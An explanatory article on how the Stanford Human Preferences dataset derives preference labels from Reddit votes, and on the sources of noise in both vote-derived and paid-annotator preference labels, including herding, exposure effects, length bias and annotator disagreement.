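# Noise in human preference labels: the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, annotator agreement and simulated annotators

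## What is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and where do its labels come from?

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is a public collection of 385,563 comparisons between answers that people wrote on the discussion site Reddit. Each entry contains a question, two answers, and a label marking the preferred answer. Developers of language models use such datasets to teach a model which of two responses people would prefer, and to test whether it has learned this. In most of these datasets, the labels come from paid workers who read two responses and pick one. SHP instead uses vote-derived labels, which its creators inferred from upvotes and downvotes that Reddit users had already cast. This was cheaper than paying workers.

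The fullest account of how SHP's labels were produced is its dataset card, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, by Ethayarajh, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023). A dataset card is the page of notes that accompanies a dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face. Ethayarajh and colleagues ask users to cite a different work, *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* by Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), which is about measuring how hard a dataset is for a given model. One use of that measure is to find mislabelled examples.

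### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which is labelled "preferred". Anyone can get two responses by prompting a language model, as Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) point out in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, but human judgements of those responses are slow and expensive to collect. The preferred response only has to be better than the other one, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so both may be right or both wrong.

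A reward model learns from many such pairs how to score responses. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a second model to write responses that score highly. This training uses only the scores, not the labels, so any mistakes the reward model learned from its labels carry over to the second model.

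The labels contain no scores, only winners, so training needs a formula that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give 0.5.

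Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people preferred. If the label in the example points to A, the penalty is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If it points to B, the penalty is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31, and the push on the score difference is 2.7 times as strong. Surprising labels therefore move the model more than expected ones, and the formula treats a surprising label the same way whether it is correct or a mistake.

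The formula allows for some inconsistency. If B's score is lower by 1, B should still win 27 comparisons in 100. Lambert describes the underlying assumption as that each response has a hidden strength, and the preferences people express are a noisy reflection of it. Whether this assumption describes the noise in Reddit votes depends on how the votes are turned into labels.

### From votes to a label

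The SHP card includes an example from askculinary, a Reddit forum for cooking questions. In November 2021, someone who had tried using tweezers on ten pounds of raspberries asked for a quick way to separate them into individual seeds. One comment explained that raspberry juice stains fade within weeks. Another, posted two seconds later, suggested an enzyme that loosens fruit tissue.

Reddit users then voted on the comments. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. The enzyme comment ended with a score of 340 and the stain comment with 166. The enzyme comment gets the label "preferred" because it was posted later and has the higher score. The score ratio is the preferred comment's score divided by the other's, which here is 340/166, or about 2.05. The label seems right, but the stain comment received 165 more upvotes than downvotes even though it does not answer the question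 at all.

SHP includes a pair of comments only if the later one has the higher score. The earlier comment has been on the page longer, so more readers have had the chance to vote on it, and this alone may explain a higher score than the later comment's. When the later comment scores higher despite having had less time, SHP's creators take that as evidence that people preferred it.

Suppose a thread has three comments, posted at nine o'clock, ten o'clock and noon, with scores of 50, 80 and 20. Of the three possible pairs, only the pair from nine and ten o'clock goes into the dataset, with the ten o'clock comment as preferred because it scored higher despite being newer. Both pairs with the noon comment are left out because the older comment scored higher. The noon comment may be the worst of the three or merely the latest, and the scores don't show which. In every SHP pair, then, the preferred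 comment is the newer one, unless both were posted in the same second. The rule deals with the unfair advantage of more time on the page, but not with other unfair advantages.

The card's list of selection criteria states this rule backwards, saying that the preferred comment is the one written "no later than" the other. The card's introduction states it correctly and explains why the reverse would not work. The data format agrees with the introduction, since the field `seconds_difference` records how long after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, and it is never negative. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) also gives the correct version. Other descriptions leave out the timing. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, defines the preferred response only as the one with more upvotes, which would let in all the pairs that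 the rule is meant to exclude.

### What is in the dataset

The creators chose 18 subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers each, where posts usually ask something and readers value answers for being helpful. They also wanted answers with some objective basis, so they included askscience but not AskAmericans. Within each subreddit, they started from the 1,000 top-scoring posts and used Reddit's search to find 25 posts similar to each one, which yielded up to 7,500 posts per subreddit.

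To be included, a post had to be an unedited text post from before 2023, not marked as adult content, with a score of at least 10. Each comment needed a score of at least 2, which meant at least one reader other than its author had upvoted it. The dataset excludes comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. It also includes no more than 50 comments from any post, so that a few huge threads don't dominate.

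| Subreddit | Pairs | Subreddit | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| askengineers | 62,888 | askphilosophy | 11,592 |
| askculinary | 50,367 | askhr | 9,331 |
| askbaking | 47,647 | askphysics | 8,360 |
| changemyview | 41,646 | askdocs | 7,219 |
| askacademia | 35,253 | askanthropology | 4,381 |
| asksciencefiction | 32,945 | askvet | 3,694 |
| legaladvice | 23,287 | askhistorians | 3,541 |
| explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | askcarguys | 3,503 |
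| askscience | 15,192 | asksocialscience | 3,041 |

Four subreddits supply more than half of the pairs, and a quarter of the dataset is about cooking and baking. The total number of pairs also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the same comment often appears in several pairs. Fifty comments can form 1,225 pairs, though the timing rule and the filters remove many of them. A comment that scores well by luck can win up to 49 pairs, and all of those labels then depend on the same luck.

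The creators intend the label to show which response is more helpful. They warn against using it to learn which response is less harmful, and note that the preferred comment is not necessarily more factual. They make a partial exception for askhistorians, where moderators are strict and expect citations, but that subreddit accounts for less than 1% of the pairs. A later extension, *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas, drawn from Reddit and the question-and-answer network StackExchange.

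### What nobody asked the voters

Some other datasets instead get their labels from instructed annotators, who compare two responses under given guidelines. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people independently compare each pair of model-written responses. The annotators rated the pair on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked neither response as valid, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check facts but were not allowed to use language models. Annotators for science and programming questions needed a relevant degree or work experience.

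Each SHP voter judged a single Reddit comment rather than comparing two. The voter may not have seen the other comment in the pair, had no instructions to reward helpfulness, and could see the score so far, which can sway a vote. The dataset's creators later compared the two comments' vote totals, which may come from largely different groups of people.

Papers that use SHP sometimes blur the difference between votes and annotations. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) says that one response in each SHP pair is "annotated as more helpful by Reddit users", which suggests that the users were asked which response was more helpful. Banerjee and colleagues are more careful. They describe the preferences as inferred from scores, and say that a score reflects visibility, humor and community norms as well as helpfulness. Votes that hundreds of people chose to cast are still informative,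 and a paid project could not easily gather them at this scale. But they only show what people upvoted, and treating the higher-scoring answer as more helpful is an assumption.

### Error, bias and disagreement

If someone could rerun a Reddit thread many times, with the same question and the same two comments but new voters each time, some labels would appear in one run and be missing from the next.

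The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated. Suppose two answers about a limping dog on askvet finish with scores of 5 for the older and 6 for the newer, although the older one is more helpful. The newer answer is then wrongly labelled "preferred". If the thread could be rerun, two of the newer answer's supporters might not open Reddit that day, so the older answer would finish ahead and the pair would not enter the dataset. Such accidents would average out over many reruns, but SHP has only one run of each thread.

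Systematic bias, as the JCGM defines it, is error that stays constant or varies in a predictable way, so it does not average out. For example, readers of askculinary might enjoy jokes so much that a joke about the tweezers outscores an older, dull but correct set of instructions in every rerun. Adding ten times as many voters would make that label more stable without making it more correct.

Annotation noise includes both. It is variation in labels that does not reflect the quality the label is supposed to measure, so what counts as noise depends on the label's purpose. The joke's label is an error only because SHP's creators want the label to stand for helpfulness, and it would be accurate for someone who wants to predict Reddit scores.

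Readers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. On askbaking, one comment recommends a bread that rises overnight and another a loaf that is ready in two hours. Some readers care most about flavour and others want bread sooner, so each group votes for the answer that suits it better, but the label records only one winner. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish errors from legitimate variation by their cause. Sloppiness, misread instructions and faulty interfaces produce errors, which better training or clearer guidelines can reduce. Ambiguous tasks and differing values produce legitimate variation, which they argue nobody should try to remove.

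Some labels fit neither side of that distinction well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes "non-attitudes", the answers of people who have no preference but give one because the task requires it. These people may well answer differently the next time, so their labels look like random error in the data even though nobody made a mistake. Instructed annotators are probably more prone to this than Reddit voters, because an indifferent Reddit user can choose not to vote, whereas the scale in HelpSteer3-Preference has no option for "equally good".

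A reward model cannot distinguish these cases from the labels alone. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons between responses of the same two kinds, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry difference is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41, whether the other 40 labels were accidents or came from people who wanted the faster loaf. With instructed annotators, a researcher can at least compare the individual labels and read the written reasons. SHP has only a net score for each comment. The enzyme comment's 340 could mean 339 upvotes and no downvotes, or 500 upvotes and 161 downvotes from cooks who thought it was bad advice.

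## Why might Reddit votes misstate which answer is more helpful?

SHP labels the newer of two comments "preferred" when it has the higher score. A comment can score higher because it is more helpful, but also because of luck, earlier votes, a better place on the page or a good joke. Of these other causes, only luck averages out as more people vote.

### Labels that rest on a handful of votes

A pair of comments with scores of 4 and 2 has a score ratio of 2, as does a pair with scores of 200 and 100. Every comment starts at 1, so if nobody downvoted, the first pair reflects three upvotes against one and the second reflects 199 against 99.

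If the two comments are equally good and voters decide independently, each vote is like a coin toss. Four votes can fall in 16 ways, and 10 of them are splits of 3 to 1 or wider. Chance alone therefore produces, 62.5% of the time, a gap at least as wide as the one between scores of 4 and 2. SHP's minimum score of 2 excludes the two outcomes in which one comment gets all four votes. Of the remaining 14 outcomes, 8 (57%) are 3-to-1 splits. The newer comment is ahead in half of those, and the pair then enters SHP with a label determined entirely by chance.

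With 298 votes, an even split would be 149 each. The standard deviation, which is the typical size of a chance departure from that, is $\sqrt{298}/2$, or about 8.6 votes. The winner's 199 votes are 50 above the even split:

$$\frac{199 - 149}{8.6} \approx 5.8$$

That is almost six standard deviations. Coin tosses would produce a split this wide less than once in 100 million threads.

Few pairs are exactly equal in quality, so it is more realistic to assume that each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the more helpful comment. If both comments were equally likely to be the better one before the vote, the odds that the leader really is better are $(0.6/0.4)^d$, where $d$ is its lead in votes. A lead of 2 gives odds of 2.25 to 1, so about 31% of 3-to-1 splits favour the wrong comment. With a lead of 100, the leader is practically certain to be better. The odds depend on the difference in votes,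 not their ratio, so filtering by score ratio alone cannot separate these two pairs. The training method in *VPO* (2024) keeps more of this information by using both SHP scores to set a target probability that people prefer one comment, whereas ordinary training would use only the winner.

Low vote counts are normal on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tracked 96,486 comments and found that most received no votes. SHP excludes such comments and starts from each subreddit's most popular posts, so the comments in a typical SHP pair probably have more votes.

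Large scores can also be weaker evidence than they look, because SHP records only the net score. Scores of 200 and 100 could come from comments with 399 and 299 upvotes and 200 downvotes each. With 1,098 votes in total, the gap varies more by chance than it would without the downvotes, and a lead of 100 is only about three standard deviations. Such heavy downvoting should be rare, since the overwhelming majority of votes on Reddit are upvotes.

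The displayed numbers may not be exact either, because Reddit has deliberately altered them to hinder spammers, a practice known as vote fuzzing. When Reddit ignores an automated account's votes, an exact count would reveal this to the account's owner, who could then build one that is harder to detect. Fuzzing at first affected the separate totals of upvotes and downvotes, which Reddit stopped displaying in 2014, according to The Daily Dot's *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system*. Until then, Reddit had vouched for each post's net score. By 2016, according to Glenski and Weninger, its administrators vouched only for the rankings and said that the displayed scores might be off.

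Reddit changed its scoring again in December 2016 to bring scores closer to plain vote counts. According to the news report *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016), Reddit's Christopher Slowe said that slight fuzzing remained. Most of this evidence concerns posts, and Glenski and Weninger believed that Reddit did not fuzz comment scores in the same way. If Reddit did shift comment scores by a point, a pair with scores of 200 and 100 would keep its label, but a pair with scores of 6 and 5 might not.

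### Herding on visible scores

The coin-toss calculation assumes that each voter ignores the others' votes. But people may vote for a comment because it already has votes, which is called herding. Herding is hard to detect in ordinary voting data, because good comments would attract votes even without herding.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomized experiment on a news site where users comment and vote. The site resembled Reddit, but the researchers could not disclose its name. Between December 2010 and May 2011, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, they randomly gave some new comments an artificial upvote, some a downvote and some no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments. Because the assignment was random, the groups were equally good on average, and any later difference between them came from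 that first vote.

The next person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, which would raise a rate of 5 in 100 viewers to 6.6 in 100. Final ratings were 25% higher on average, and MIT News reported that these comments were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. An artificial downvote attracted more downvotes, but upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair rating cancelled out the effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on which votes happen to come first.

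Muchnik and colleagues found herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The reason for this difference is unknown. The 25% figure may therefore be a poor guide to askbaking or askengineers, but a better one to changemyview, where people often argue about politics.

Glenski and Weninger later ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. From September 2013 to January 2014, one program picked a new post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Another did the same with new comments on a post that was gaining popularity. The programs voted after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the researchers recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes.

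| Experiment | Effect of one upvote on average final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments on an unnamed site | +25% | No significant change |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit comments | No significant change | −37% |

SHP consists of Reddit comments, and Reddit comments show the reverse of the pattern Muchnik's team found. The most likely reason is that the two sites arranged comments differently. The unnamed site that Muchnik's team studied sorted them by time, so an extra vote changed a comment's displayed score but not its position. Reddit sorts them by votes and by default displays only the top 200. In a large thread, one early downvote may push a comment out of view, and Glenski and Weninger think this is probably why the downvoted comments did so badly. If so, much of the 37% loss came from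 a smaller audience rather than from readers copying each other.

These averages are sensitive to a few hugely popular comments, which account for much of the total. When Glenski and Weninger used rank-based tests, which give such comments less weight, comments with an artificial upvote did differ significantly from untouched ones. That difference faded if the upvote came an hour late. So herding on upvotes probably occurs among Reddit comments, but its size is uncertain, and the +25% from another site can't be used as an estimate for Reddit.

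*Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* warns that its labels may differ from those users would produce if they voted independently, without seeing the scores. It also says it is unclear whether this herding changes a person's preferences permanently or only temporarily.

Herding matters most for pairs like the one with scores of 200 and 100, which looked safe above. In an extreme case, voters ignore the content and choose each comment with a probability equal to its share of the combined score. Both comments start at 1, so the first voter is equally likely to pick either. That comment then leads 2 to 1 and wins the next vote with probability 2/3. This process, known as Pólya's urn, makes every possible split of the votes equally likely. Among 298 votes there are 299 possible splits, and 200 of them are 199 to 99 or wider. Two equally good comments would therefore end up at least that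 far apart 67% of the time, compared with less than once in 100 million for independent voters. Real voters do read the comments, so the actual probability is somewhere between these two figures. The gap of six standard deviations measures certainty only if the votes are independent.

### Unequal exposure and different voters

The older comment in an SHP pair has had more time to collect votes, but not necessarily more readers. Suppose an older comment gets an unlucky early downvote and sinks down the page. Only 400 people read it, and 10% of them upvote it, for a score of 40. A newer comment near the top has 1,000 readers, of whom 5% upvote it, for a score of 51. The newer comment is labeled "preferred" even though its readers were half as likely to upvote it as the older comment's readers were to upvote the older one.

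An experiment by Lerman and Hogg, which Glenski and Weninger describe, shows how much a post's position can affect its ratings. Participants read and rated posts in different orders. Random order gave the least biased ratings. Ordering by popularity gave highly inconsistent ratings, because small early differences changed the outcome. Reddit can hardly use random order, since its readers would have to read through a lot of dull comments.

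The timing rule still helps. It also offsets some of the herding, because the older comment usually had the first chance to benefit from early upvotes. The rule fails when the older comment has moved down the page, and SHP doesn't record where each comment appeared.

The two scores may also come from different people. A question on askscience might first attract the subreddit's regulars, some of them scientists, and then, if the post becomes popular, many readers with less background. If the older comment has sunk by the time they arrive, its score comes mostly from the regulars and the newer comment's score mostly from the later readers. Even if every vote were sincere, the difference between the scores would not show which comment either group found more helpful.

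Readers can upvote both comments, so scores can misstate which one most of them find more helpful, even when the same people read both. Suppose 60 of 100 readers find a detailed answer more helpful than a short one but upvote both, while the other 40 prefer the short answer and upvote only that. The short answer gets 100 upvotes and the detailed one gets 60. If the short answer is newer, SHP labels it "preferred", though most readers would choose the detailed one in a direct comparison. Adding more readers with the same preferences and voting habits would not change the label.

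People who vote may not resemble those who only read. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) estimated that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view, but did not measure this directly. Reddit's users as a whole are also disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, as SHP's creators note. A label that accurately records what these voters liked can therefore be wrong about what a different group would find helpful.

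### What people upvote

An upvote means that a user likes something or thinks others should see it, according to *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site. A good joke meets both criteria, and so does a comment that expresses what a community already believes. On changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, some voters may upvote the side they agree with. On asksciencefiction, an inventive theory about a film may get more votes than a correct but plain answer, though it is not obvious which is more helpful there.

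Downvotes do little to correct this. Glenski and Weninger note that Reddit discourages them unless a contribution is spam, off-topic or otherwise improper. A reader who follows that advice will not downvote a wrong answer if it is polite and relevant.

Many readers also can't tell when an answer is wrong. On askdocs or legaladvice, many voters lack the knowledge to judge the replies, as the people asking often do. They can recognise a confident tone and a clear explanation more easily than a wrong dose or a misquoted law.

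Paid annotators also have trouble spotting false claims. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write answers using search results. They then had a language model break each answer into claims, corrupt the claims in believable ways and put the answer back together. Annotators whose guidelines explicitly mentioned truthfulness preferred the uncorrupted answer in 74.5% of 556 pairs, so they chose the answer with false claims about a quarter of the time. Someone scrolling through Reddit will probably check less carefully.

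*Chatbot Arena* (2024) has similar evidence from volunteers. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena site see answers from two language models and vote for the better one, so unlike Reddit voters, they compare the answers directly. The site's researchers took random samples of these votes and asked experts to judge the same answers. When one model was much weaker than the other, visitors agreed with the two experts 73% and 78% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 90% of the time. The researchers attributed the gap mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That explanation is less convincing for a second comparison, with a different weaker model, where visitors agreed with one of the experts more often (83%) than the experts agreed with each other (79%).

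### Do people who read both answers choose the higher-voted one?

The most direct check would be to show people both comments from an SHP pair, without the scores, and ask which is more helpful. No published study appears to do this. The closest substitute is the work of Rosset and colleagues on Stack Exchange, where users also vote on answers. Their annotators compared two answers on a six-point scale with no tie option.

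| Answer expected to win | Compared with | Pairs | How often people chose the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-voted human answer | Worst human answer to the same question | 134 | 79.1% |
| Top-voted human answer | Answer to a related question | 422 | 73.9% |
| Top-voted human answer | ChatGPT answer with false claims | 556 | 61.0% |

People usually chose the top-voted answer over the worst one, so votes contain information about quality. But these were extreme pairs. SHP also contains pairs whose scores differ by a single point, and for those the share choosing the higher-scored answer would probably be well below 79%.

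Annotator error also caused some of the disagreement. In the second comparison, one answer had been written for a different question, and annotators still chose it 26% of the time. If they make that many mistakes when the right choice should be fairly clear, the 21% of cases in which they rejected a top-voted answer can't all be evidence against the votes. GPT-4, given the same instructions, chose the top-voted answer over the worst one 94% of the time. This may overstate how good the votes were, since Rosset and colleagues suspected that the model had seen Stack Exchange during training.

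The two answers also differed in style, so the 61% doesn't cleanly measure whether people notice false claims. The same annotators preferred an ordinary ChatGPT answer to the top-voted human one 57% of the time. The human answer therefore started at a disadvantage, and false claims in the other answer gave it only a modest lead.

Rosset and colleagues also trained a small model on votes alone, using 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, to give answers with more upvotes higher scores. They tested it on 500 difficult research questions with answers written by language models such as GPT-4, ChatGPT and Vicuna. At least three people judged each pair of answers. The model agreed with the majority 38.3% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. People preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's in 94% of cases, and on those pairs the model agreed with them 28% of the time.

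The model did worse than guessing, so it must have learned to favour something that people disliked in these answers. Random errors in the votes would only have made it less certain and pulled its agreement down towards 50%, not below it. Rosset and colleagues blamed noisy votes and two other things: the model had never seen off-topic answers, and language models write in a different style from Stack Exchange users.

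Their further experiments suggest that the 38.3% agreement was mainly due to style. When they added off-topic answers to the training data, agreement fell slightly, to 34.2%. When they also added pairs of answers written by ChatGPT, it rose to 56.5%, and with all their additional kinds of training pairs it reached 66.8%. The original votes stayed in the training data throughout. The 38.3% is therefore stronger evidence that votes on human answers were a poor guide to machine-written answers in 2023 than that the votes were wrong about the human answers.

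SHP has the same limitation, since people wrote all of its comments. Banerjee and colleagues got weak results from training on SHP in 2026. They suspect the vote-derived labels, because restricting the topics and filtering by score did not solve the problem. But they also stress the importance of matching a dataset's responses to the kind a model should produce. Having people re-judge a sample of SHP pairs would help separate these explanations, because a mismatch in style can't make a label wrong about which of two Reddit comments is more helpful.

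## Why do people who are asked to compare two answers disagree?

One way around the problems with Reddit votes is to hire people to read both comments in an SHP pair and choose the more helpful one. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hiring 13 experts in seven fields to compare answers to questions from explainlikeimfive and askhistorians, two of the subreddits in SHP. In 65 pairs, both answers were Reddit comments, one with many upvotes and one with fewer. Averaged across the fields, experts chose the comment with more upvotes 62.4% of the time. The only law expert chose it in 6 of 10 pairs, and the only technology expert in 4 of 10.

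These samples are small, but experts in the same field often disagreed with each other, so the votes can't be the cause of every mismatch. Suppose two annotators compare answers to an askengineers question about whether a wooden deck can support a hot tub. One answer is long and confident, and the other briefly recommends an inspection. The annotators may choose differently because one skimmed, they understand "helpful" differently, one can't check the load calculation, or one favors long answers. One may have no real preference and pick an answer anyway, or one may want instructions while the other mainly wants to avoid an accident. The dataset contains one vote for each answer in every case, but hiring more annotators helps with only some of these causes.

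### Carelessness and unclear criteria

Careless mistakes are the easiest to fix. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because people had left pairs incomplete, failed attention checks or behaved oddly in other ways. Adding annotators also helps if their mistakes are independent. If each one makes a mistake 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10% of the time and a majority of five 6%. But if a tedious task makes everyone skim the second answer, they will all miss the same things.

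Unclear criteria are harder to detect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may apply that meaning consistently, so asking people to repeat their judgments won't reveal the problem. Adding annotators makes the majority label reflect the most common reading of the word, which may not be the one the dataset's creators intended. Clearer guidelines would help more, as would separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity.

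### What annotators can't check

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), most of the annotators were computer science graduate students, but they judged answers to explainlikeimfive questions on subjects such as history, politics and biology. They told the researchers that they often didn't know the topic and struggled to tell whether an answer was correct, even with access to Wikipedia. They spent about two minutes on each pair, while the experts that Xu, Song and colleagues hired reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

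Experts also give different reasons for their choices than crowdworkers do. Xu, Song and colleagues compared 50 of their experts' written justifications with 50 from crowdworkers on an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 and the crowdworkers in 20. Experts based their choice on completeness twice as often (12 against 6), while crowdworkers more often favoured answers that were concise and specific. Some of this gap may exist because the two groups judged different questions. The crowdworkers' justifications were also optional and much shorter, so they had less room to mention each reason.

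A person's expertise can be narrower than their profession. When computer science researchers in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reviewed cases where a model disagreed with their judgment, they deferred to the model more often on topics outside their specialty. A surgeon relabelling askdocs questions about skin rashes might do the same.

Hiring more people who lack the relevant knowledge can make the labels worse. Suppose a false claim about the deck's load limit is so plausible that each annotator has only a 40% chance of choosing the better answer. A majority vote of five annotators would then be right 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 only about 2%.

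### Length and confident style

People who know the subject can still favour an answer because of how it is presented. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer response, and others in which they favoured responses that matched their own beliefs.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in medicine. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons of answers from language models without knowing which model wrote each one. The answers they chose were longer on average. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers tested which features predicted the clinician's choice. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, and the clinicians' ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551.

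Clarity and completeness are real merits, and the two sets of features largely predict the same choices, since using all the features together reached only 0.731. The results therefore don't show that half of each choice was superficial. Clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as more harmful (4.0%) or less accurate (2.1%). But in 46% of comparisons, the chosen answer scored no better on harmlessness than the rejected one, so the preference label doesn't indicate which answer in those pairs is safer.

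In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested lawyers in a similar way. They had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers compared them. The lawyers chose the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Better documents tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to be longer instead and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a better document as much as being shorter hurts it. The association with length may not be a bias, because careful legal analysis often takes more words.

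When Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments for each task, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. Pooling evidently removed much of the random error. But it can't remove any preference for longer answers that most of the lawyers shared, and in this experiment such a preference would usually have led them to the intended answer.

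There is less evidence here about the effect of an assertive tone. Elhassan and colleagues warn that a response may win because it is fluent or confident, but they didn't measure confidence separately. They found that refusing to answer or escalating the case made almost no difference to clinicians' choices, but few answers refused or escalated.

### Answers without a settled preference

The idea of non-attitudes, or answers from people who have no preference to report, comes from survey research. In 1964, Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers poorly predicted their later answers to the same question. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. When surveys added an "I don't know" option, the distribution of answers changed sharply.

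Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators give such answers too. They accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than giving an opinion on public policy, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They worry more about value judgments, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

Their most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, which depend on what the person happens to notice. For example, someone rated a neutral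 answer about whether Kanye is a good role model as 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, and they depend on how the researchers interpreted each case.

People are also inconsistent when they compare the same two responses again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". In some of the other comparisons, they may only have switched to "about the same", which was also an option.

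Someone who picks response A 80% of the time would give the same answer twice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two people who both prefer A this strongly would also agree only 68% of the time. Almost a third of comparisons can therefore end in disagreement even if everyone has the same underlying preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out inconsistent annotators. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated an inconsistency ratio:

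$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that a person rates prompts on the same theme alike. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating was above or below 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 changed labels when they drew only from the more consistent half and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half, but gives no total. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

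The choice of annotators clearly affects the labels, but the test doesn't show that the excluded people lacked real preferences. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who distinguishes a mild question about privacy from a dangerous one gets a higher ratio than someone who rates everything about privacy the same. The filter may therefore remove discerning or permissive people along with careless ones. PluriHarms contains ratings of single prompts rather than comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

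More annotators help with non-attitudes if enough of them do have a preference, because the random answers tend to cancel out and the people with a preference decide the majority. If nobody has a preference, the majority label is random however many people vote, or it follows a shared habit such as choosing the longer answer. Offering a "no preference" option or repeating questions would reveal some of these cases. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a \$5,000 annotation project would cost \$250.

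### People who want different things

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared texts for psychological depth and agreed barely more often than expected by chance. But six of the seven made overall choices that closely followed their own judgments of a particular quality, which wouldn't happen if they were clicking at random. Some cared more about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy. Seven people are too few to show how common each preference is.

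Professional training doesn't remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses about mental health. They agreed poorly despite shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. Each could explain a coherent clinical philosophy behind their ratings, and these philosophies led them to rate the same response differently.

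Low agreement between experts doesn't by itself show why they disagree. Two law graduates in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) chose which of two legal arguments would be more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, and would have agreed on about 90 by guessing. They may have had different ideas of a good argument, or the arguments may have been so similar that the graduates were partly guessing.

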